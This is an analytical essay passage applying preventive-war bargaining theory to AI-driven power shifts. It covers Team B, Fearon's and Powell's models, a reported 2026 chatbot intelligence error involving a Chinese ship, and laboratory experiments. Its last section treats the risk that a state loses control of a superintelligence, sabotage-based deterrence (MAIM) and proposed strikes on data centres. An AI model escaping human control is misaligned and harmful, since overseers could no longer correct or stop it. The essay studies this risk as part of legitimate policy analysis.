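The low forecasts of the 1960s left American intelligence open to the opposite charge, that it was complacent. In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, let groups of outside experts review the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and reach their own conclusions. The best-known group, usually the one meant by "Team B", was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet objectives. It complained that the official analysts counted hardware and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about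 nuclear war as Americans did. It believed the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B had a point about mirror-imaging, which Garthoff also criticises in the earlier estimates. But its own reasoning could be very strange. It found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed one without anyone noticing. It also expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many by then. Some American officials thought the Backfire might threaten the United States itself, but Garthoff notes that the Soviets eventually deployed it for use nearer home, as the CIA had expected.

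Worst-case reasoning can become impossible to refute, as in the submarine argument. If planners who find no weapon conclude that it may be hidden, a peaceful rival cannot prove that it doesn't have one.

### Whether intentions can be known

Team B wanted analysts to pay more attention to what the Soviets intended. Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever learn each other's intentions with confidence. Leaders have reasons to lie, and a peaceful state might sign a treaty or cut its forces, but so might an aggressive one that is waiting for a better opportunity. Charles Glaser answers that a state doesn't need to be certain, because it can act on what it thinks is likely and revise its view as evidence comes in.

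Whether diplomacy can make preparations unnecessary depends on the stakes. In the example with the 2 per cent threshold, evidence that cut the chance of war from 5 per cent to 1 would make preparing a waste of money, and diplomacy might sometimes provide that evidence. But if the government thought that defeat meant the end of its independence, and valued that at $100 trillion, preparations that halved the loss would be worth buying even if the chance of war were only one in 5,000, and no amount of good behaviour by a rival can show that the chance is lower than that. So Glaser's approach may work for ordinary disputes but fail when a state fears that its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

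In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions, using British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on military capabilities, which they had the staff to track. Leaders relied more on their own beliefs and on personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev while his agencies were still watching the Soviet arsenal. But Neville Chamberlain also trusted his impressions, and he came home from his first meeting with Hitler thinking Hitler would keep his word.

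### Estimating what cannot be counted

Once satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites, analysts could count the missiles, and the belief in a missile gap ended within months. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that AI has no equivalent of the missile count, because much of the important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Counting data centres doesn't show how much military AI a rival has, since civilian and military centres look alike.

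Planning for the worst case also requires an upper limit on what an enemy could do. Analysts in 1956 could work out roughly the largest attack a bomber fleet could mount because they knew how much each bomber could carry and how far. That limit is much harder to estimate for an AI system that can write software, do research and help design other weapons, so a cautious planner might have to assume that almost any attack is possible.

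Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are a poor substitute for counting a rival's weapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did well on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. But a general would want to know whether the model could get into a particular defended network, stay there unnoticed and still have access on the day a war began. That depends on stolen passwords, trained crews and years of preparation, none of which the test measures, so a high score can overstate a rival's military strength. A low score is not much reassurance either, because a government may have a stronger model that it has never shown anyone.

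Kreps thinks this uncertainty makes the period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertainty could last a long time. She would therefore like development to move quickly, provided that rivals can follow it through published evaluations, disclosures about models and estimates of the compute behind them. AGI might then make crises safer by simulating how each side would interpret the other's moves.

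Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety. He also expects AGI, at least for work done on a computer, by the end of 2027. If he is right about the date, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody hurries.

A faster AI race would shorten the period in which planners have to guess at a rival's capabilities, but their guesses during that period would be worse because assessments would go out of date sooner. If a rival's AI doubles in capability every two years, a six-month-old assessment understates it by about a sixth. If it doubles every three months, it is already four times as capable as the assessment suggests.

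Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency. She assumes a moderate amount of it, though she acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary edge might prefer secrecy. The effect of transparency also depends on what it reveals, since leaders act on what they believe about AGI, as Karl Mueller stresses. In 1961, satellite photographs reassured Americans by showing that the United States was ahead, but they also exposed the Soviet leaders' bluff, and a year later the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba.

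### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military looking like any other report.

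Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and found the error. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Biddle's claim in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction goes well beyond this evidence. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

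The case is also poor evidence that AI will start wars by itself. A person asked the question and passed on the answer, officers sent up the aircraft, and other people stopped the operation. Analysts have made similar mistakes without AI, as they did with the ten Bisons. The case doesn't count against Kreps's hopes for AGI either, because it involved an ordinary chatbot. If anything, it fits her warning about the years before AGI.

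The incident shows how AI can make a guess look like a finding. Readers of the report had no easy way to see that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Because the cargo was supposed to be nuclear, waiting seemed much riskier than acting, so the military had reason to act before anyone was sure. Planners can justify acting on a small chance only if someone has checked that the chance is real. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

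## Power shifts and the logic of preventive war

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship once they had checked the facts, but facts alone would not prevent every war. Two governments can agree about how strong each is, how strong each will become and what each wants, and still fight because one is gaining power and cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger.

### Why war is a puzzle

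Wars destroy things that both sides want, so it is odd that states don't settle first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. A weaker state gets a smaller share, but both sides can still gain by settling. If one person would win four fights in five, fighting is worth $60 to the stronger and nothing to the weaker, so both would gain from a split of $75 and $25.

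Fearon argues that most explanations of war don't show why states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Anarchy explains why nobody stops an attack, but not why a state would choose to attack over such a deal. The claim that a declining state attacks before its rival gets stronger is also incomplete, because the rival doesn't want a war while it is weak and could offer concessions to prevent one.

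He finds two convincing answers. States may have secrets about their strength or resolve and reasons to bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, so neither side knows what the other would accept. Or they may have a *commitment problem*, in which both prefer some deal to war, but one will later have reason to break the deal and nothing can hold it to its promise.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the usual models, a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would always concede it. But in the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and went to war after it had become fairly confident of them.

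### What a rising state cannot promise

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states compete each year for a prize worth 1, such as that year's revenue from a disputed region. Both value next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's. If *d* is 0.9, owning the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. A war gives the winner the prize permanently and costs the declining state *c*. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and a higher probability p₂ in any later year.

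The declining state compares two amounts:

- fighting now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c;
- waiting is worth at most 1 + d × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c].

The 1 in the second line is the whole of this year's prize, which is the most that the rising state can hand over to buy peace. The bracket is what a war would be worth to the declining state next year. It can't expect a better deal than that later, because its stronger rival will offer only just enough to keep it from fighting. If the first amount is larger than the second, multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition for an attack:

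d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²

If d = 0.9, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 2, fighting now is worth 3 to the declining state (half of 10, minus 2). Fighting next year would be worth only 1, or 0.9 after discounting. The state can get at most 1 this year by waiting, so waiting is worth at most 1.9, and it attacks. The condition holds because 0.13 is greater than 0.02.

Both states know that war is wasteful. If the rising state would also lose 2 by fighting, it too would get only 3 from war, whereas a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state. The rising state would agree to that split this year, but next year it could demand nine-tenths of the prize. The declining state would give in, because keeping a tenth for ever is worth 1, the same as fighting then. Fearon notes that the declining state has a similar commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse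 terms, it would not need to fight now.

In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. Levy puts more weight on the chance of a later war, but Fearon shows that leaders can have a sufficient motive to attack without expecting one.

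The model assumes that the rising state always wants more of the prize. If abundance left that state content with its half, it might keep to the old terms. This possibility is a reason for optimism, but the declining state would have to trust its rival to remain content under every future government.

### When war costs too much

If the cost of war rises to 10, fighting is worth 5 − 10, or −5. The bare condition still implies war, since 0.13 is greater than 0.10, but only because it allows the rising state to demand 1.7 of a prize of 1. No bargain can give the rising state more than the whole prize, so the declining state's income from next year on cannot fall below zero. If the declining state receives the whole prize this year and nothing afterwards, peace is worth 1 to it, which is much better than the −5 from fighting.

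With this limit in place, the declining state gains by attacking only if the damage it would suffer in a war is worth less than 4, or two-fifths of the value of holding the whole prize forever. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any prize, which is one reason to doubt that nuclear powers would fight over a shift in bargaining strength. But the floor of zero assumes that a dominant rival could do nothing worse than take the prize. Leaders who expected the rival to destroy their state or kill their people would be comparing war with an outcome well below zero.

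The prize in this example stays the same size every year. Growth would change both how much the winner of a war could gain and how much the war could destroy.

### Size, speed and certainty

With the original cost of 2, a fairly small shift is enough to cause war. The declining state attacks if its rival's chance of victory will jump from 50 per cent to more than about 58 per cent.

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. The next table spreads the same 20-point rise over four years and shows how much of the prize the rising state must hand over each year to keep the peace.

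| Year | Rising state's chance of winning | Value of war to the declining state | Share it must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 55% | 2.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 onwards | 70% | 1.0 | 10% |

The declining state ends up just as weak as it did when the whole shift came in one year, with a tenth of the prize. But because the shift is now gradual, the rising state can compensate it along the way. With the one-year shift, preventing war required a payment of 2.1, more than twice the prize available.

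Powell proves more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If both are patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down only if the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points in one period. If war would destroy half, no jump is large enough. These thresholds are higher than Fearon's because the declining state in Powell's example makes the offers and so keeps the surplus.

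Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, and if surprise gives a large enough advantage, that chance amounts to a sudden shift in power. Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both countries would have preferred to avoid.

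The last factor is how certain the shift is. If the sudden shift has probability *q*, and the two states otherwise stay evenly matched, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 2*q*) to the declining state. It therefore attacks if it thinks the shift is more than 39 per cent likely. If the shift would leave it with nothing, as a rival's decisive strategic advantage might, the threshold falls to 26 per cent.

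A state that acts on either threshold may well attack a rival that is doing nothing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, build their theory of preventive war on this kind of uncertainty. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

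AI doesn't fit neatly into the division between military investment and economic growth, because the same data centres could produce both military power and ordinary wealth. A threat might persuade a government to give up a secret weapons plant, but it probably wouldn't persuade one to give up economic growth.

### Buying off a rival or slowing it down

A rising state has a strong interest in limiting its own rise. If it could hold its future chance of victory at 57 per cent instead of 70, it would avoid war and get an outcome worth 7 instead of 3. Fearon thinks this explains "compensation" in older European diplomacy, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. But a limit reassures other states only if it is hard to undo, and a neighbour's gain of a province is much harder to undo than a promise to leave some computer chips switched off.

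In 1914 Russia, the rising state, had nothing so solid to offer. Its growing army worried Germany and Austria-Hungary, and its leaders might have been glad to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon calls such a deal too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, even if Russia had promised restraint.

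A declining state has options besides preventive war. Levy mentions alliances, but expects great powers to hesitate to rest their long-term security on partners who may not last. The state could also rebuild its own industry, but this takes time, so it suits a slow decline better than a fast one. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, adds limited containment short of war. In his model, states don't know whether their interests conflict. Containment reduces a rising state's incentive to pose as friendly while it grows stronger, so its good conduct becomes better evidence of its intentions.

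Or the declining state could keep enough forces to deter its rival forever. Powell points out that this can be so expensive that war looks cheaper, even if power isn't shifting. Imagine a state that produces 100 a year and spends 20 of it on deterrence. It could instead fight a war that it has a 90% chance of winning. Victory would end the need for deterrence but permanently reduce its output by 5. Counting defeat as zero, war leaves it with 85.5 a year on average, and armed peace leaves it with 80. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." The United States paid for deterrence for decades without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship, so leaders can overestimate how unbearable a long rivalry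 will be.

### What past wars suggest

The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy, more cautiously, treats prevention as one motive among several that can contribute to a war, not as a separate type of war. The motive depends partly on whether leaders think they can win now with acceptable losses, so weak states rarely act on it. An overwhelmingly strong state also has less reason to act, because a small rival's growth is no immediate threat to it.

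Fearon's reading of 1914 supports Levy. German leaders feared Russia's growth and accepted a serious risk of war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The preventive motive made them more willing to take that risk, but it probably would not have caused the war by itself.

Levy also thinks both sides can have the motive at once. Before the Franco-Prussian War, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. In such cases, at least one side has usually misjudged the trend, or the two are measuring power differently. This could easily happen with AI. One government might watch its rival's progress in research while the rival watched the first government's growing stock of chips, and each could conclude that its relative power would decline.

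The theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expected, while the usual data record only how strong states actually were. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. Looking at pairs of states, they found that as one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other became more likely to attack it.

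This result is useful support for the theory because it suggests that leaders respond to expected power shifts, but it has two weaknesses. A forecast made by scholars may differ from what a frightened cabinet believed at the time. The shifts in the historical record also came from ordinary growth and rearmament, so they offer little evidence of how leaders would respond to a shift several times faster than any in the data.

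### Why AI might shift power quickly

The main reason to expect such speed is that AI can help build better AI, which then speeds up the research again. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of respondents saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

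Rapid AI progress makes a short lead more valuable. If a country is one year ahead, its systems are 1.4 times as capable as its rival's when AI capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every two months. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might also compound into a larger one, because the leader can use its better AI for the next round of research.

They argue that a shift on this scale would weaken the usual ways of making promises credible. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a state that AI had made much richer. The risk to its reputation deters a state from breaking a promise only if other states can punish it later, and they may not be able to punish one with a decisive strategic advantage.

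Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If capability improved gradually, rivals could develop similar systems and roughly keep up. So anyone who expects a race for superintelligence to produce a dominant winner is also predicting the kind of rapid shift in power that gives the loser most reason to attack.

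The delays in procurement and production that sceptics point to could make the shift much slower. If AI would eventually raise one side's chance of victory by 20 points, but the weapons reached the army steadily over eight years, the shift would be only 2.5 points a year. With the numbers used earlier, the rising state could concede enough to avoid war at every step. Spies might also steal the leader's methods before the leader had gained much from them.

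Slow adoption helps only if it spreads the change fairly evenly. A state might spend seven years building compatible drones, networks and missiles with little effect on the balance, and then, in the eighth, install the software that makes them work together. Its rival would have seven years to anticipate the 20-point shift, and would then face nearly all of it in a single year.

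## Whether a richer future makes war less attractive or victory more valuable

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the prize states compete for stays the same size every year, but AI-enabled abundance would make it grow enormously. States would then have more to lose by fighting, since a war could wreck the growth before anyone enjoyed it. But the winner would control a much richer future, perhaps permanently. Whether abundance makes war more or less attractive depends on which effect is larger.

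### Why the future usually helps cooperation

A well-known result in game theory supports the optimists. Game theorists call the weight that players give to later rounds the *shadow of the future*, a phrase associated with Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Suppose two states each gain 3 a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it gains 5 this year, but the other then stops cooperating and each gains only 1 a year from then on. The cheater gains an extra 2 now and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only for a government that cares more about this year than about all later years combined.

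*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested this idea in the laboratory with a game of the same kind, in which chance decided whether there would be another round. Players cheated significantly less when another round was more likely, much as the theory predicts.

This mechanism works only if the victim can retaliate later, which a conquered state cannot do.

### When victory removes the rival

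Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed how this exception can lead to war even when neither side makes a mistake. Both sides would gain in the short run by settling their dispute. But if doing better than an opponent now makes a state stronger later, the rewards of winning a war compound, and a state that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

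Growth can make such conflicts more wasteful. In an earlier model, from *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), the two sides waste more when they value the future more and when their resources could grow faster. But the model doesn't allow them to settle, so it can't explain why they would choose war over peace.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, do allow settlement. Two states compete for a prize every year, and because neither trusts the other to disarm, both pay for arms even in peacetime. A war destroys part of this year's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then keeps the whole prize every year and no longer needs arms. War breaks out if

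d/(1 − d) × A > D

Here A is what the two sides together spend on arms each year, D is what the war destroys, and *d* is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, as in Fearon's model. The fraction d/(1 − d) is the combined weight of all later years, which is 9 when *d* is 0.9. The two sides fight when a war would cost less than permanent armed peace, as in Powell's example of costly deterrence. War can break out even if there is no limit on what one side can pay the other.

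Greater wealth does not make war more likely in this model. If the prize, arms spending and destruction all grow tenfold, both sides of the inequality also grow tenfold, so which side is larger does not change. If arms spending stays the same while the other two grow, war becomes less likely because there is more to destroy.

Growth that is still to come is more dangerous. Suppose the two states spend 2.5 per cent of their output on arms, the world average in 2025. With *d* at 0.9, never having to pay for arms again is worth 22.5 per cent of one year's output, so a war that destroyed more than that would not be worth fighting. If output will be a thousand times larger from next year on, and the share spent on arms stays the same, the saving is worth 225 times this year's output. No war could destroy that much this year. Lasting damage would still deter both sides, because a war that permanently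 cut output by more than 2.5 per cent would always destroy more than it saved.

### Splitting points or flipping a coin

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played in pairs for 100 points a round, and the instructions did not mention war. Each player chose whether to split the points or flip a coin for them.

If both chose to split, each received 50 points a round, minus a fee of 30 that represented the cost of arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. In the first round the winner received 40 points, after the same fee and another 30 for damage, and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds the winner took all 100 points and the loser got nothing. The players chose only once per pairing, knowing the chance that each round would lead to another.

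| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from flipping | Players who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Flipping destroys 30 points once and saves the pair 60 in every later round, so the theory predicts that players will switch from splitting to flipping when the chance of another round passes one in three. The results show a big jump in flipping where the theory predicts it. Very few pairs settled in the longer games, because one player who wanted to flip was enough to prevent a settlement.

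The results are weaker evidence about how much the length of the future matters. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent increased the average advantage of flipping from 15 points to 75, but the share of players who flipped hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. About a quarter flipped even when there was no further round and flipping left them 15 points worse off on average. The design also left no room for trust to develop, since a pair that chose to split could not change its mind later or agree to stop paying for arms.

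*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's model of a power shift in an experiment. One player offered to divide a prize, and the other could accept or pay to gamble for all of it. After the first round, the proposer's chance of winning the gamble rose from 30 to 70 per cent. Once the players had some experience, they rejected 51 per cent of first offers when there was a 30 per cent chance of another round and 63 per cent when there was a 70 per cent chance. Among offers of at least half the prize, the rejection rates were 45 and 61 per cent. Rejections were more common when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts, but it also predicts no rejections when that chance was 30 per cent. Part of the reason may be that proposers offered less than the theory assumes, an average of 63 per cent instead of 73.

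In a more hopeful experiment, Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, found that players who met repeatedly put much less effort into taking each other's resources. This was because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much early conflict. To make peace, players first had to leave themselves vulnerable and refrain from plundering opponents they had beaten. This kind of peace is possible only if the losers survive to play again, which McBride and Skaperdas rule out.

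History offers some support for the idea that states will make large sacrifices to remove a rival permanently. In an earlier version of their paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) argue that the United States did not accept the advantageous peace Japan was seeking near the end of the Second World War because the Allies wanted to crush the Axis powers so completely that they could never recover as Germany had after 1918. Anger and domestic politics could also explain the decision. McBride and Skaperdas also suggest that people who identify closely with the future of their nation or faith may be harder to reconcile because they care so much about what comes later.

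### Whether a victory won with AI would last

In these models, victory is so valuable because it is permanent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. AI might also make it easier to hold on to power. Human soldiers and officials can lose faith in a regime, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

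A state has much less reason to attack if its victory would not last. Rendall and colleagues point out that it might not be able to eliminate a rival's AI programme. A country that had lost its data centres but kept its scientists could start again, and it would have a new reason for revenge. The attacker would then have to keep spending on arms after already paying for a war.

Even without a war, rivals could lose much of the growth by sabotaging each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China. Growth is highest if the two cooperate, yet in the simplest version each does best to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes this rivalry worse, whereas in Axelrod's account repetition would help the two cooperate.

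### A power shift with abundance still to come

The following illustration, which isn't part of Fearon's paper, extends his model of a power shift to a growing prize. As before, *d* is 0.9, a war costs the declining state 2, and that state's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year and 30 per cent afterwards.

If output stays at 1 a year, attacking is better than waiting by 1.1. Now suppose output rises to 1,000 from the second year:

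- attacking now is worth 0.5 × (1 + 9,000) − 2, or 4,498.5;
- waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10,000 − 2), or 2,699.2.

Attacking now leaves the rival better off than peace would, by about 1,799 times this year's output. The rising state could prevent the war only by paying its rival roughly that much, but it has only this year's output to offer.

An optimist will object that the cost of war should grow too, since a modern war could ruin the future as well as the present. Suppose that instead of costing 2, war destroys a fixed fraction of all present and future output. The table shows how large that fraction must be before the declining state prefers to wait.

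| Yearly output from next year on (this year = 1) | Peace holds if war would destroy more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.94% |

The last figure, though it looks absurd, follows from what the declining state can expect next year. A more destructive war is less attractive to it this year, but also weakens its threat to fight next year, so the rising state can then keep the peace by offering it a smaller share. If war would destroy 99 per cent of everything, the declining state would receive only 0.3 per cent of the prize from next year on, so it prefers to fight a terrible war now, while its chances of winning are even.

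The timing of growth matters as much as its size, because the danger comes from wealth that both sides expect but neither has yet. If output had already reached 1,000 before power began to shift, the rising state would have that much to pay with this year, and the threshold would fall back to 57 per cent.

Borrowing could also help. McBride and Skaperdas note that power shifts cause wars only when side payments are limited, and that states could get around this limit if they could borrow against future income. But somebody would have to make the rising state repay its debts once it was dominant. The rising state could instead hand over something lasting now, such as a copy of its best AI model. The copy would cost almost nothing to produce and might give the rival a source of future wealth, though it would also reduce the rising state's military lead.

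### How much danger a rich state would accept

The extended model treats a thousand times as much wealth as a thousand times as valuable. Drexler's logarithmic measure gives a very different result.

Suppose a state can attack now, with an even chance of taking everything or keeping only 0.01. Or it can accept peace with a tenth of the total, at some risk that its rival will later overrun it and leave it with the same 0.01. If the total is 1 and utility is logarithmic, a safe tenth is worth ln 0.1, or −2.3. Attacking is worth half of ln 0.01, which is also −2.3, so any risk of being overrun later makes attacking the better choice.

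If the total is 1,000, a safe tenth, or 100, is worth 4.6, while attacking is worth 1.15. The state now prefers peace as long as the risk of being overrun is below 37.5 per cent.

| Total wealth | Largest risk the state would accept in peace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 37.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 43% |

The prospect of great wealth is a strong argument for peace. A state that would gamble on war in a poor world would tolerate considerable danger in a rich one rather than fight, because even a tenth of that world's wealth would be a fortune.

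But growth cannot raise the risk of conquest that a state will accept in peace above 50 per cent, its chance of losing the war. To a very rich state, whether it owns a tenth or everything matters far less than whether it is conquered, so it chooses whichever course makes conquest less likely. If it expected a 60 per cent chance of being conquered after choosing peace, it would attack, however rich peace would make it.

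A state more confident of winning tolerates less risk to its share in peacetime. With a 90 per cent chance of winning a war for a total of 1,000, it would attack even if its tenth of that total were perfectly safe. If offered half of the total, it would accept peace only if the risk to that half was below about 4 per cent.

Peace is more attractive when war would be destructive. If war also destroyed 99 per cent of the total of 1,000, victory would leave the state with only 10, so it would accept a risk of up to 62.5 per cent to keep its 100.

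These risks cover the whole future, so a state that looks further ahead can accept less danger each year. A 2 per cent annual risk of being overrun adds up to 37.5 per cent in about 23 years. A government planning for a century could accept less than half a per cent a year if it wanted to stay within the same total.

### Making the smaller share safe

Whether abundance discourages war therefore depends mostly on whether the weaker state can be sure of keeping its share. This is true even of a state that values twice as much wealth twice as highly. In the power-shift example with thousandfold growth, if the rising state could guarantee the declining state a tenth of all future output, war would have to destroy 80 per cent of output to deter the declining state from attacking. Without the guarantee, war would have to destroy 99.94 per cent. With a guarantee of half, the declining state would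 have no reason to attack even if war destroyed nothing.

Patell and Guest think that credible limits on how the United States could use its power, even imperfect ones, might keep rivals from becoming worried enough to start a preventive war. This assumes that the rivals are still unsure whether the United States will dominate them. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be much harder if the rivals are confident that it will.

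*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. A rising state that could bind itself this way would solve the commitment problem at the centre of Fearon's model. But the declining state has to decide before power shifts whether to attack, and the AI systems that could bind its rival may not exist until afterwards.

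## Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI

Even a perfectly binding promise to share wealth would be worthless if the state that made it lost control of its own AI. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting in ways they did not intend. Fear of it gives states a motive for attack that does not depend on conquest:

1. A rival may build an AI that it cannot control.
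2. The harm from such an AI would not stop at the rival's borders.
3. Once the AI is powerful enough to do that harm, it will be too late to stop it.
4. So a state that stops the rival's programme beforehand may be acting in self-defence.

An attack meant to stop a rival from losing control of its AI would be preventive, but it doesn't fit Levy's account of a declining state that fears a rising one. Even the strongest state in the world could have this reason to attack a much weaker one.

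### Why a friendly rival is no safer

Americans trust Britain with nuclear weapons, but that trust would not protect anyone if a British laboratory lost control of a superintelligence. The signs of peaceful intent that Kydd describes, such as treating weaker neighbours well, do not show whether a country's engineers can control what they build.

Money doesn't help much either. A guaranteed tenth of all future output greatly weakened the reason to attack when a government feared domination by its rival. It might persuade a government to accept a small risk of losing everything to an uncontrolled AI, but it would not reduce that risk.

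The danger also applies to a state's own programme. Suppose two countries are each building superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent. If one country destroys the other's programme and carries on with its own, the chance falls only to 10 per cent.

A government might knowingly risk losing control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

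Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

### Proposals that rely on force

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. They therefore propose the same policy for both fears, in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage (mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM). They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

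Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in TIME in March 2023, because he expects a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined the ban. In a later addendum, he explained that this included countries that threatened nuclear retaliation. He was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first, and he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

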